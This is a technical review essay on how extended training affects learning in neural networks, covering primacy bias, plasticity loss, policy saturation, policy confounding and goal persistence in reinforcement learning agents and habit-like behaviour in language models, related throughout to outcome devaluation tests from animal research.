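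The artificial agents in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) could not learn from evidence they had already collected. The paper opens with a different problem, which is closer to habit. A guitarist has spent long nights practising a passage with an awkward fingering. A friend shows him a better one, which he understands and can play, but in rehearsal he returns to the old one. He fails to use what he knows, as an overtrained rat seems to.

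### Too many updates on too little experience

Nikishin and colleagues define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. A network overfits when it matches the details of a few examples so closely that what it learns does not apply to others.

Their first experiment tested an extreme case of this. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to run with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others estimate how good those actions are. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and normally updates its networks once per step. In this experiment, it collected 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

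An agent that performs poorly also collects poor experience, so the data might have caused the failure. To check, the researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. This showed that the buffer contained enough information to learn the task, but the first agent's networks had been unable to learn from it.

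The remedy was to reset some or all of an agent's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tried this on three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | Simulated robots, from numerical readings | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
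| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, at the best settings found for each version. The margin of error is wide for Soft Actor-Critic, whose 95 per cent intervals overlap, and narrower for the other two. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled Soft Actor-Critic's performance. Where primacy bias did not seem to be a problem, as with a simulated cheetah, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

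The primed robot's problem came from the number of updates per piece of experience, which is one of several things "longer training" can mean for a machine. None of this is overtraining in the sense used for rats, because the rats had mastered the lever before the extra practice began and the robot had not mastered anything.

Resetting the network would not fix insensitivity to devaluation. Agents recover quickly after a reset because they relearn from the replay buffer, so if the buffer still recorded the old reward for pressing a lever, a reset agent would learn to press it again. Emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance.

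### Measuring how well a network can still learn

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) directly measured how well a network can still learn. They copied the network at different points in its training, trained each copy to imitate an arbitrary new function for a fixed number of steps, and recorded the remaining error. They say the network has lost capacity if later copies end with larger errors.

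In a controlled test, researchers trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They then repeatedly replaced the second network with a new random one, until the first had trained on 30 targets. Errors generally grew from one target to the next, most of all in small networks, but in networks with about a million parameters, earlier training helped with later targets.

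The researchers also tested three kinds of agent that play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. They trained saved copies of these agents for 50,000 steps on random targets. In most games, copies saved later in training were on average only "modestly worse" than earlier ones.

The damage was greater where rewards were rare. Lyle and colleagues measured it using what they call feature rank, the number of independent directions in which the outputs of a network's last hidden layer vary. A network with a very low rank represents different situations in nearly the same way, so it can't easily learn to value them differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents seldom score, some agents' features collapsed almost completely. The collapse is not always permanent, since one agent's features collapsed and recovered in a version of Pong with fewer rewards, and the agent then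 learned the game.

Their remedy gives the network extra outputs and penalises it when these drift from scaled copies of their starting values. This improved the average result over 57 Atari games, mainly through gains in games where the original agent had played worse than people. It also slowed learning in a few games, but the slowdown shrank or disappeared when the researchers doubled the width of the layer before the output.

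### Two thousand tasks, and fifty million steps of one

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the most extensive demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, was tested on 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

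Well-tuned networks reached 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. The *Nature* paper reports that loss of plasticity can be severe over many tasks but may not appear over a few.

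Another experiment added new image classes to a single task, five at a time, until there were 100. For the first 40 classes, a network that kept training did better than one trained from scratch on the same images. After that it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy a little at a time. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant learned to walk at the first friction level and then did worse with each change.

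They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. This version comes closest to overtraining, because nothing about the task changed after the ant had learned it. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. This result is nearly the opposite of a habit, because the ant lost the behaviour it had practised, whereas an overtrained rat presses its lever faster and more steadily than before.

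Most of the ant's network units had become dormant by then. The remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few of its least useful units. It scores the usefulness u of each unit by a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit has a low score if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero. The algorithm gives such a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. It protects new units from replacement for a while, because their outgoing weights of zero give them the lowest scores. Replacement is slow, at about one unit every 200 updates for a layer of 512 units in the task with 100 classes.

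On that task, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity. For the ant, the researchers combined it with a slight penalty on large weights, because results without the penalty depended too much on the exact settings. The combination kept improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone prevented the worst of the decline but kept the weights too small for the ant to commit to a good way of walking.

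### What goes wrong in the network

A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If its input becomes negative for every example, the unit is dormant. It always outputs zero, and the training signal no longer reaches its incoming weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists this among the proposed causes of plasticity loss, along with collapsed feature rank and very large weights.

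No single proposed cause explains every case of plasticity loss. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested several in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* and found that networks often lose plasticity without dead units. Plasticity loss was more closely connected to the curvature of the loss landscape, meaning how sharply a network's error on a new task changes as its weights change. When the curvature is high, a weight update that is slightly too large can increase the error.

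They also described a fault in Adam, the most common method for setting the size of training steps. Adam divides a short-term average of the gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) by the square root of a longer-term average of the squared gradient. Once a network has memorised a task perfectly, its gradients are tiny and both averages shrink. If the task then changes suddenly, the short-term average reacts first, so Adam divides a large number by a small one, which produces a large training step.

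With Adam's usual settings, if the gradient jumps from almost zero to a steady 1, steps are immediately about 3 times their normal size, and 6.5 times after ten updates. In one experiment, these oversized steps left most of a network's units inactive. In this case, a long period of perfect performance did create the conditions for the later failure to learn. Changing two of Adam's settings prevented the failure without altering the network.

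In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) identified another cause, the size of the numbers a network has to predict. They trained networks to output random values with a constant added, then gave them new random values to learn. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new values, even though the task had not changed during the original training. Value estimates in reinforcement learning also grow as an agent improves. If an agent earns a reward of 1 on every step and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, its prediction of the total should rise from near zero to 100. That growth should largely stop once performance levels off, so it cannot be the main reason for any harm caused by training beyond that point.

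The same paper compared sudden changes with gradual ones. Networks memorised random labels for a set of images, and the researchers replaced between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time. They made smaller replacements more often, so that every network had the same number of training steps and the same total number of replaced labels. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm. Replacing 10 per cent quickly reduced the networks' ability to learn, and larger replacements did more damage. The length of training therefore did not determine how much learning ability was lost, and it matters mainly because it prolongs exposure to a harmful kind of training.

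### Remedies ahead of explanations

Networks lose the ability to learn for several independent reasons, so Lyle and colleagues argued in 2024 for combining remedies. They recommended layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The combination almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on various artificial tasks and also helped on Atari games.

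Later results complicate the advice. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization increased the loss of plasticity in their experiments, but they name batch normalization, which rescales signals across a group of examples, so their result need not contradict the one for layer normalization. More directly, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained Soft Actor-Critic agents on three simulated control tasks with noise in their observations and actions. Resets combined with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, which suggests that a remedy that works by itself can interfere with another.

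Researchers still have no agreed explanation. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a unified theory for reinforcement learning and a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, that researchers can add to existing algorithms. Some months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still considered the causes unclear in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the amount of plasticity a PPO agent loses depends significantly on how widely its policy varies its actions.

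Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, but that the main problem on the hardest noisy tasks was instability from learning value estimates from other value estimates. If most of the plasticity loss comes early, it may already have occurred in a copy saved when performance first levels off, and a copy trained ten times as long may be little worse. Dohare and colleagues' ant shows that this does not always hold.

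### A slow policy in an undamaged network

Longer training can slow relearning even if every unit in the network works. Under the usual learning rule, a policy changes very slowly once it gives one action a probability close to 1. The constructed example below shows how slowly.

An agent chooses between pressing a lever and doing nothing, and pressing earns 1 more. Let p be the probability of pressing and x its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that x = 0 means indifference. Policy gradient methods change x in proportion to how much a small change in x would raise the average reward. With exact gradients and a suitable unit of time, this gives:

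dx/dt = p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh x)

where cosh x is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. At indifference the speed is 0.25. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0099, and at 0.999 it is 0.001. Adding up the time needed from x = 0 gives:

t = 2x + 2 sinh x

where sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. If the reward difference then reverses, so that pressing earns 1 less, the formula for dx/dt only changes sign. The policy goes back through the same values at the same speeds, and returning to indifference takes exactly as long as the training did:

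| Probability of pressing after training | Log-odds x | Time to train | Time to return to indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 108 | 108 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,013 | 1,013 |

An agent that presses 99.9 per cent of the time performs almost the same as one that presses 99 per cent of the time, but it takes more than nine times as long to relearn. Relearning from 99.9 per cent takes 1,013 units of time, and the agent spends 905 of them getting down to 99 per cent. Halfway through relearning, it still presses about 99.8 per cent of the time, so an experimenter who looked only then might conclude that the change had not affected it.

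Relearning takes even longer if the new difference in reward is smaller than the old one. In Moskovitz and colleagues' lever task, pressing earned an average of 0.4 more than leisure at first and 0.1 less later. Under this rule, losing the preference would take four times as long as acquiring it. If pressing and doing nothing both earned zero after the change, the gradient would be zero and the agent would keep pressing indefinitely.

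Extended training slows an agent much less if it stores values in a table. In another constructed example, the agent updates the value of pressing by Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q), starting from zero, and the reward r then changes from 1 to −1. After 20 training trials, Q is 0.88 and falls to zero in about 6 more trials. After 200, Q is almost exactly 1 and falls to zero in about 7. Ten times as much training adds only about one trial because Q cannot rise above 1, whereas log-odds can keep growing as long as training continues.

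Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) studied this slowness, which they call policy saturation, in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. In one experiment, agents had three options, of which only the third gave any reward on average, and started out choosing the first almost every time. Agents using the ordinary policy gradient rule learned nothing in 1,000 steps, even with exact gradients.

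In another experiment, an agent learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and halfway through, the researchers swapped the actions for left and right. Agents using the ordinary rule, with the settings that had worked best before the swap, never recovered. They used a linear method without hidden layers, so dead units and collapsed features could not have caused this failure.

Garg and colleagues' solution was to change the learning rule. The ordinary rule multiplies each update by how surprising the agent's choice was, which is almost zero when the policy is nearly certain. Their version drops this factor for the chosen action and adjusts only that action's score, according to whether the reward was better or worse than expected. After the swap, the car's returns were far below expectation, so the scores of its usual actions fell and it began to try others. It recovered with the same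 kind of settings.

A more common precaution is an entropy bonus, extra reward for keeping the policy varied. If the bonus has weight τ, the equation in the lever example becomes:

dx/dt = (1 − τx) × p(1 − p)

The log-odds now stop growing at 1/τ, however long the training lasts. With τ at 0.25 that limit is 4, a probability of about 98 per cent. After the reversal, the bonus and the reward both push the agent away from pressing, and it returns to indifference in at most about 37 units of time, so beyond a certain point longer training no longer slows relearning.

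But the factor p(1 − p) also multiplies the entropy bonus, so the bonus is much better at preventing saturation than at undoing it. Adding it only after the probability had reached 0.999 would at first speed up relearning less than threefold. In practice it may not help at all. When Garg and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the ordinary rule in the car task and a similar one, performance did not improve.

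The lever example probably exaggerates the slowdown for many deep networks. Adam enlarges small gradients, and a network shares weights between situations, so learning in one can change the policy in another. But the example could also understate the slowdown because it uses exact gradients. A real agent has to learn from its own choices, and if it presses the lever with probability 0.999, it tries doing nothing only about once in a thousand choices.

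Lyle and colleagues' measurement can help distinguish saturation from lost plasticity. If the network, given a fresh output layer, learns random targets as well as a new network does, its slowness in the original task is more likely to come from an overconfident policy.

### Responding without learning

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues wrote their measure of plasticity as a formula that also makes clear how it differs from a devaluation test. If θ stands for a network's current weights, its plasticity is:

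P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

Here θ* denotes the weights after a fixed amount of further training on a new task (2,000 steps in their experiments), ℓ is the remaining error, E is the average over many possible tasks, and b is a fixed baseline. The formula depends on θ only through θ*. A devaluation test with frozen weights measures behaviour at θ, before any further training. Two networks could therefore have the same plasticity but respond differently to devaluation.

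Both combinations can occur in the lever example if a light tells the agent whether the food is good or spoiled, and the agent has separate log-odds for each setting of the light. An agent trained for a long time with both settings presses 99.9 per cent of the time for good food and 0.1 per cent for spoiled food. An agent trained briefly, and only with good food, ignores the light and presses 90 per cent of the time in either case.

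| Agent | Devaluation score D, weights frozen | Time to return to indifference after the reward for good food reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Long training, uses the light | 0.999 | 1,013 |
| Brief training, ignores the light | 0 | 13 |

The agent that relearns more slowly is almost perfectly sensitive to devaluation, while the one that relearns quickly is completely insensitive. These differences come from saturation, but damaged units could also make an agent slow to relearn yet sensitive to devaluation. A unit that cannot learn can still pass on a signal if its output varies, and a network may need only a few such units to respond to a light.

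Dohare and colleagues point out that engineers almost always freeze a network's weights before using it, including in language models. Loss of plasticity can affect a frozen network's responses only through what the network failed to learn before it was frozen. The slow re-adaptation of Han and colleagues' robot in its maze is therefore evidence about plasticity rather than habit.

Lost plasticity can still interfere with a devaluation test. If the experimenter devalues the outcome by updating the network's weights, a network that learns poorly may not acquire the lower value, and would then keep working for an outcome it still valued. To prevent this, the experimenter could continue the update until long-trained and briefly trained copies refused the outcome equally often.

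Collapsed features are a harder problem. If a network's last hidden layer produces nearly the same output whether the light signals good or spoiled food, the output layer has no difference to respond to, and the agent will be insensitive at the first test. Lyle and colleagues saw collapse mostly in agents that rarely earned rewards and played badly. An agent that has mastered its task must still distinguish situations that call for different actions, but it may not distinguish good food from spoiled food if it never had to during training.

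## What a network stops tracking once its policy has converged, 2023 to 2026

A network that is working properly can lose a response because its own behaviour has made the response unnecessary. An agent that is still exploring meets many combinations of circumstances and needs several pieces of information to tell them apart. Once it settles on one way of doing a task, some of those combinations stop occurring, and it can do equally well with less information. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. It could cause immediate insensitivity in an ordinary network without a separate habit system.

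### A signal that becomes redundant

In the main example, an agent crosses a small maze to reach either a green goal or a purple one. A green or purple signal at the start shows which goal is correct. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so the network also receives a record of recent observations.

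Early in training, the agent wanders, and its location doesn't indicate which signal it saw. With practice it learns the two shortest routes, along the top of the maze after a green signal and along the bottom after a purple one. From then on, an agent on the top route has always seen green, so the network can choose correctly from location alone and ignore the signal after the first step.

To test this, the researchers put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from the top route to the bottom one and vice versa. An agent that had seen green therefore ended up in a place it had previously reached only after seeing purple. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal, although the rule for earning the reward had not changed.

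The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone placed it in a situation from outside. Let Φ(s) be the part of a situation s that the network uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for the probabilities of what happens next. R^π is the reward under the policy. The term do(Φ(s)) covers every situation that fits the description Φ(s), including those the policy never reaches. In the maze, Φ(s) is the location. Reaching the green goal always earns 1 under the practised policy. If someone put the agent there regardless of the signal, it could earn 1 or lose 1.

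Suau and colleagues also checked which information the network was using by switching the signal in its record from green to purple and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell of the maze. By 30,000 steps that effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting point kept growing. Like a devaluation test, these checks measured the network's immediate response rather than how fast it could relearn.

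### Long training or narrow experience

Suau and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. They tested the agents at intervals rather than training separate groups for different lengths of time, so early and late performance can be compared. The PPO agents' average score on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they committed to their routes. The same happened in two other simple environments.

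Further results suggest that narrow experience causes the loss, and that longer training matters because practice narrows the agent's experience. The researchers also used DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from a replay buffer of past steps. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 steps still coped with the ice long after they had found the best routes. Those with a buffer of 10,000 steps got worse, because nearly identical recent runs had replaced the exploratory ones. Taking random actions 10 per cent of the time protected the agents with the small buffer, and 20 per cent protected the PPO agents. A large buffer may only postpone the loss, since long enough training will fill it with practised routes, as may have happened to Han and colleagues' robot.

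Random actions did not help in every environment. In one, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but it cannot see whether it has the key. After practice, it can assume that it has the key whenever it is far along the corridor. This assumption is false if it starts near the door. Random actions presumably seldom take the agent that far without the key, so they don't correct the assumption.

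The learning rule may also matter. Policy gradient methods can weight an update by an action's value or by its advantage, which is how far that value exceeds the average for the situations the network treats as alike. Suau (2025) shows in *Breaking Habits* that the advantage includes a factor of 1 − P, where P is the share of those cases in which this exact situation and action occur. A combination that makes up 99 per cent of the cases has a factor of 0.01, while one that makes up 1 per cent has a factor of 0.99. Weighting by advantage therefore gives rare cases more influence on each update than weighting by value does.

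In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while agents trained with plain values did not. PPO normally uses advantages and still failed in the 2023 experiments, so this protection is limited. No weighting of the examples can help with cases that never occur during training. Suau reports that what the network learns to use can also depend on the number of examples in each update and on whether the algorithm rescales the advantages.

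### From a signal to the value of an outcome

None of these experiments changed what an outcome was worth, so applying them to devaluation is an inference. The effect might arise in a variation on the maze where a lamp at the entrance shows whether today's food is good or spoiled. The agent should press a lever on good days and leave by another door for a small reward on spoiled days. Early in training, it sometimes wanders to the lever on a spoiled day, so remembering the lamp is useful. After long practice, it reaches the lever only on good days, so being at the lever is enough to predict good food without remembering the lamp.

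An experimenter could then freeze an early and a late copy of this agent, show each the lamp that signals spoiled food, and place each directly at the lever. If policy confounding has occurred, the late copy should press the lever and the early copy should not, which would be an effect of training length on immediate insensitivity. If the copies started at the entrance, both should avoid the lever, and the experimenter would miss the effect. Balleine and colleagues found the reverse pattern in thirsty rats trained on a chain and a lever. The rats adjusted the action nearest the reward but not the earlier one, so policy confounding explains their behaviour poorly.

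In a simpler case, the food is good throughout training, and nothing rewards the network for staying sensitive to its value. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a related example in which an agent can lack a reason to tell two situations apart. With one choice of numbers, the agent meets the first situation 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time. Its usual action works about equally well in both, so it loses almost nothing by treating them as the same. It needs the distinction only once it switches to a different action, which earns 2 in the first situation and loses 20 in the second. If it still treats the two as one, its average return is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20, or −0.2.

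A lack of reward for a response does not by itself erase the response. Consider again a policy that scores pressing as h + gv, where v signals the food's value and is 1 for good food. Suppose that early training with both kinds of food has taught the agent to press 98 per cent of the time for good food and 12 per cent for spoiled food. The agent then trains on good food alone until its score for pressing rises from 4 to 8. Because v is always 1, ordinary gradient updates raise h and g by the same amount. The effect on the devaluation score D depends on how the input represents spoiled food:

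| Value of v for spoiled food | D after early training | D after more training on good food alone | D after long training with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

If v is 0 for spoiled food, the rise in h makes the agent press more for it. If v is −1, the rises in h and g cancel out and the agent stays as sensitive as before. Weight decay changes this by gradually shrinking the difference between h and g to zero. The last column assumes that decay holds the score for good food at 4, with h and g at 2 each. Weight decay is also one of the remedies for lost plasticity, so a setting that helps a network keep learning could make it less sensitive to devaluation.

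These numbers are invented, and a deep network has many more ways to store a response.

### Agents that became more flexible with practice

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend in a navigation task. Their agents had to find an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocked a shortcut into the corridor in some episodes and was missing in others. The researchers fixed the proportion of episodes without the wall for each agent, at between 10 and 80 per cent.

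Each agent trained for 6 million steps after it began to reach the target regularly. At 36 points during those steps, the researchers froze a copy and tested it in 50 episodes with the shortcut open and 50 with it closed. All the agents soon mastered the closed maze, but their use of the open shortcut continued to grow. By the end, agents that had met an open shortcut in 10 per cent of training episodes used it about half the time. Those that had met one in at least 30 per cent used it nearly always.

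This complicates the advice to save a briefly trained copy when performance levels off. If an experimenter judged performance by the closed maze alone, the early copy would be less flexible than the late one. Garr and colleagues' rats, which became sensitive to devaluation only after prolonged training with sparse rewards, may have developed similarly.

The agents' networks also suggest that using a cue does more to preserve its representation than seeing it does. Agents that rarely met an open shortcut saw the pink wall most often, and early in training their networks were best at distinguishing its presence from its absence. Later, the networks of agents that met more open shortcuts became better at this, as those agents learned to use the wall to choose a route.

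Longer training removed a response in the T-shaped maze, where the agent's routes no longer required it, but strengthened a response in the shortcut maze, where open shortcuts kept making it useful. This suggests that variety in training may matter more than length. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent fits this idea, since it still followed the cue to a rare goal after long training. The rats that alternated between two levers also fit, since they stayed sensitive to devaluation through long training.

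Varied training can protect sensitivity to devaluation only if the variation affects the choice that the experimenter will later test. The signal in the T-shaped maze varied between episodes throughout training, but the network still stopped using it after the first step. To keep an agent sensitive at a lever, a designer would need some training episodes in which the agent is already at the lever and the food is spoiled.

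The shortcut study does not show how much variety is enough. Liu and Borisyuk report no agents trained with the shortcut always closed, so their lowest level of variety is a shortcut that was open in 10 per cent of episodes. Agents at that level had probably not finished learning to use the shortcut when training ended. Agents that met an open shortcut in 80 per cent of episodes levelled off after about 2 million steps and still nearly always used it after another 4 million. But the target kept its value throughout, so the study did not test devaluation.

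### Which goals persist through later training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how an agent's training history affects what it pursues in unfamiliar environments. They trained PPO agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with another goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different sequence of goals. After training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

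The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices, one per object, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than one trained on the red cross alone. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about the new feature. After a red diamond, for example, training on a red cross strengthened the preference for red but produced only a weak preference for crosses. The order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore affect the final preferences.

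Every stage lasted 3 million steps, so Brown and Young did not test whether more training on the first goal would have made its influence last longer. Some two-stage agents trained on the same goal twice, but Brown and Young do not analyse them as a test of training length. They also trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs could affect individual cases.

In Brown and Young's model, the value of the current goal grows like the log-odds in the lever example with an entropy bonus, so it levels off at 1/τ, where τ is the weight on keeping the policy varied. With their fitted τ of 0.698, that limit is about 1.43. The model predicts that overtraining has no further effect once the first goal's value reaches this limit. Brown and Young also raise the possibility that far longer training could make earlier values and striking features less important, which is the opposite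 of what the overtraining hypothesis suggests.

The lasting preference for blue diamonds is not insensitivity to devaluation, because the second stage in this part of the study contained only the new goal, and the agent never received evidence that blue diamonds had become worthless. Variety in training also had a different effect here. Agents trained on more features later pursued more kinds of object, presumably because every goal they had met during training was worth reaching.

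## Heavier fine-tuning of language models, 2025 and 2026

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on something narrower, by having it imitate worked examples or by rewarding its own answers. The devaluation test is unusually easy to run on such a model because an experimenter can freeze the weights and tell the model, in a sentence added to the prompt, that the points it has been earning are now worthless.

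As of November 2026, no published study appears to have tested for insensitivity to outcome devaluation in copies of a model with different amounts of fine-tuning. The closest experiments either change an outcome's value without varying the training, or vary the training without devaluing anything.

### Consequences that made no difference to begin with

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They gave seven models many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

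Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome was tied to each.

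Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could do better work, since their entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries from the ordinary prompt when the prompt urged them to make an effort.

Much like Killcross and Coutureau's overtrained rats, the models chose the better outcome when offered a choice and then worked equally well for both outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman had not given the models any extra training. Their experiment measured an immediate response to the stakes, which the models lacked from the start.

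A model like this cannot show a training-length effect, because it has almost no sensitivity to lose. If the 51.2 per cent figure is accurate, a complete loss of sensitivity would lower the win rate by 1.2 points. An experimenter would need about 27,000 judged pairs for each copy of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level. Losing the whole response to the effort instruction would lower the win rate by 26.8 points, which about 50 pairs per copy would be enough to detect.

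Some consequences did affect the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor. Such outcomes might give an experimenter the initial sensitivity that the test requires. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the topic rather than to the consequences of winning.

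Reinforcement learning might also create sensitivity that a model lacks at first. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) compares a model before and after one reinforcement learning run in a maze. After the run, a pattern in the model's internal activity better predicted the reward still to come. The study measures only these two points and does not test whether the model would abandon a devalued goal, but its result is a reason to measure sensitivity at several stages of fine-tuning.

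### Copying the commonest action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found something closer to a habit in small language models (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026). They tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mainly on a game with several buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own average. The prompt listed every button the model had pressed so far and the reward from each press.

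To measure what they call frequency bias, the researchers took short histories of random presses in a ten-button game and repeated the last press up to 100 more times. They then measured the probability that the model would press each button next. After many repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even though another button in the history had given a higher reward. The largest model did so 14 per cent of the time.

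This resembles Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's rule for habits, in which repetition strengthens a habit regardless of reward. In the language model, though, the repetition is in the prompt and the weights do not change. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from pretraining, the initial training on text. Text is full of repetition, so copying what came before presumably often predicts what comes next.

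The smaller models then received 30,000 training updates, which rewarded them for what they earned in the game after reasoning in writing. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model went from choosing the most frequent button 70 per cent of the time to choosing it 35 per cent of the time. In histories with many repetitions, the share stayed high. Reinforcement learning therefore weakened this habit-like tendency without removing it, whereas the overtraining hypothesis predicts that further training would strengthen it.

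The researchers also measured how many of the available buttons the model tried during a game. This share had fallen at 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 it was 12 per cent higher than before training. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 updates would have concluded that training made the model less flexible.

They also found a gap between knowing and doing. They asked the largest model to calculate a score for each button, with a larger bonus for buttons pressed less often. In one of their examples, the score is the button's average reward plus √(1/n), where n is the number of presses. A button pressed four times with an average of 0.54 scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04.

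The model identified the button with the highest score 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows this gap. However, they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model before that training, and their main training results are for the two smaller models. After training, those models came closer to the best possible reward, which is consistent with a narrower gap but is not a direct measurement of it.

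Both tests use fixed weights, so they measure immediate behaviour. However, the rewards are listed in a prompt, and neither test devalues an outcome that the model had been trained to earn.

An agent can also get habits from its memory. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave simulated people habits from a list of 571 that researchers had observed in everyday life. A language model set the strength of each habit to suit the character's personality. The agents did not acquire these habits through practice, so the habits provide no evidence about the effects of extended training.

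### Longer pretraining makes weights easier to disturb

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. The researchers did not find this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

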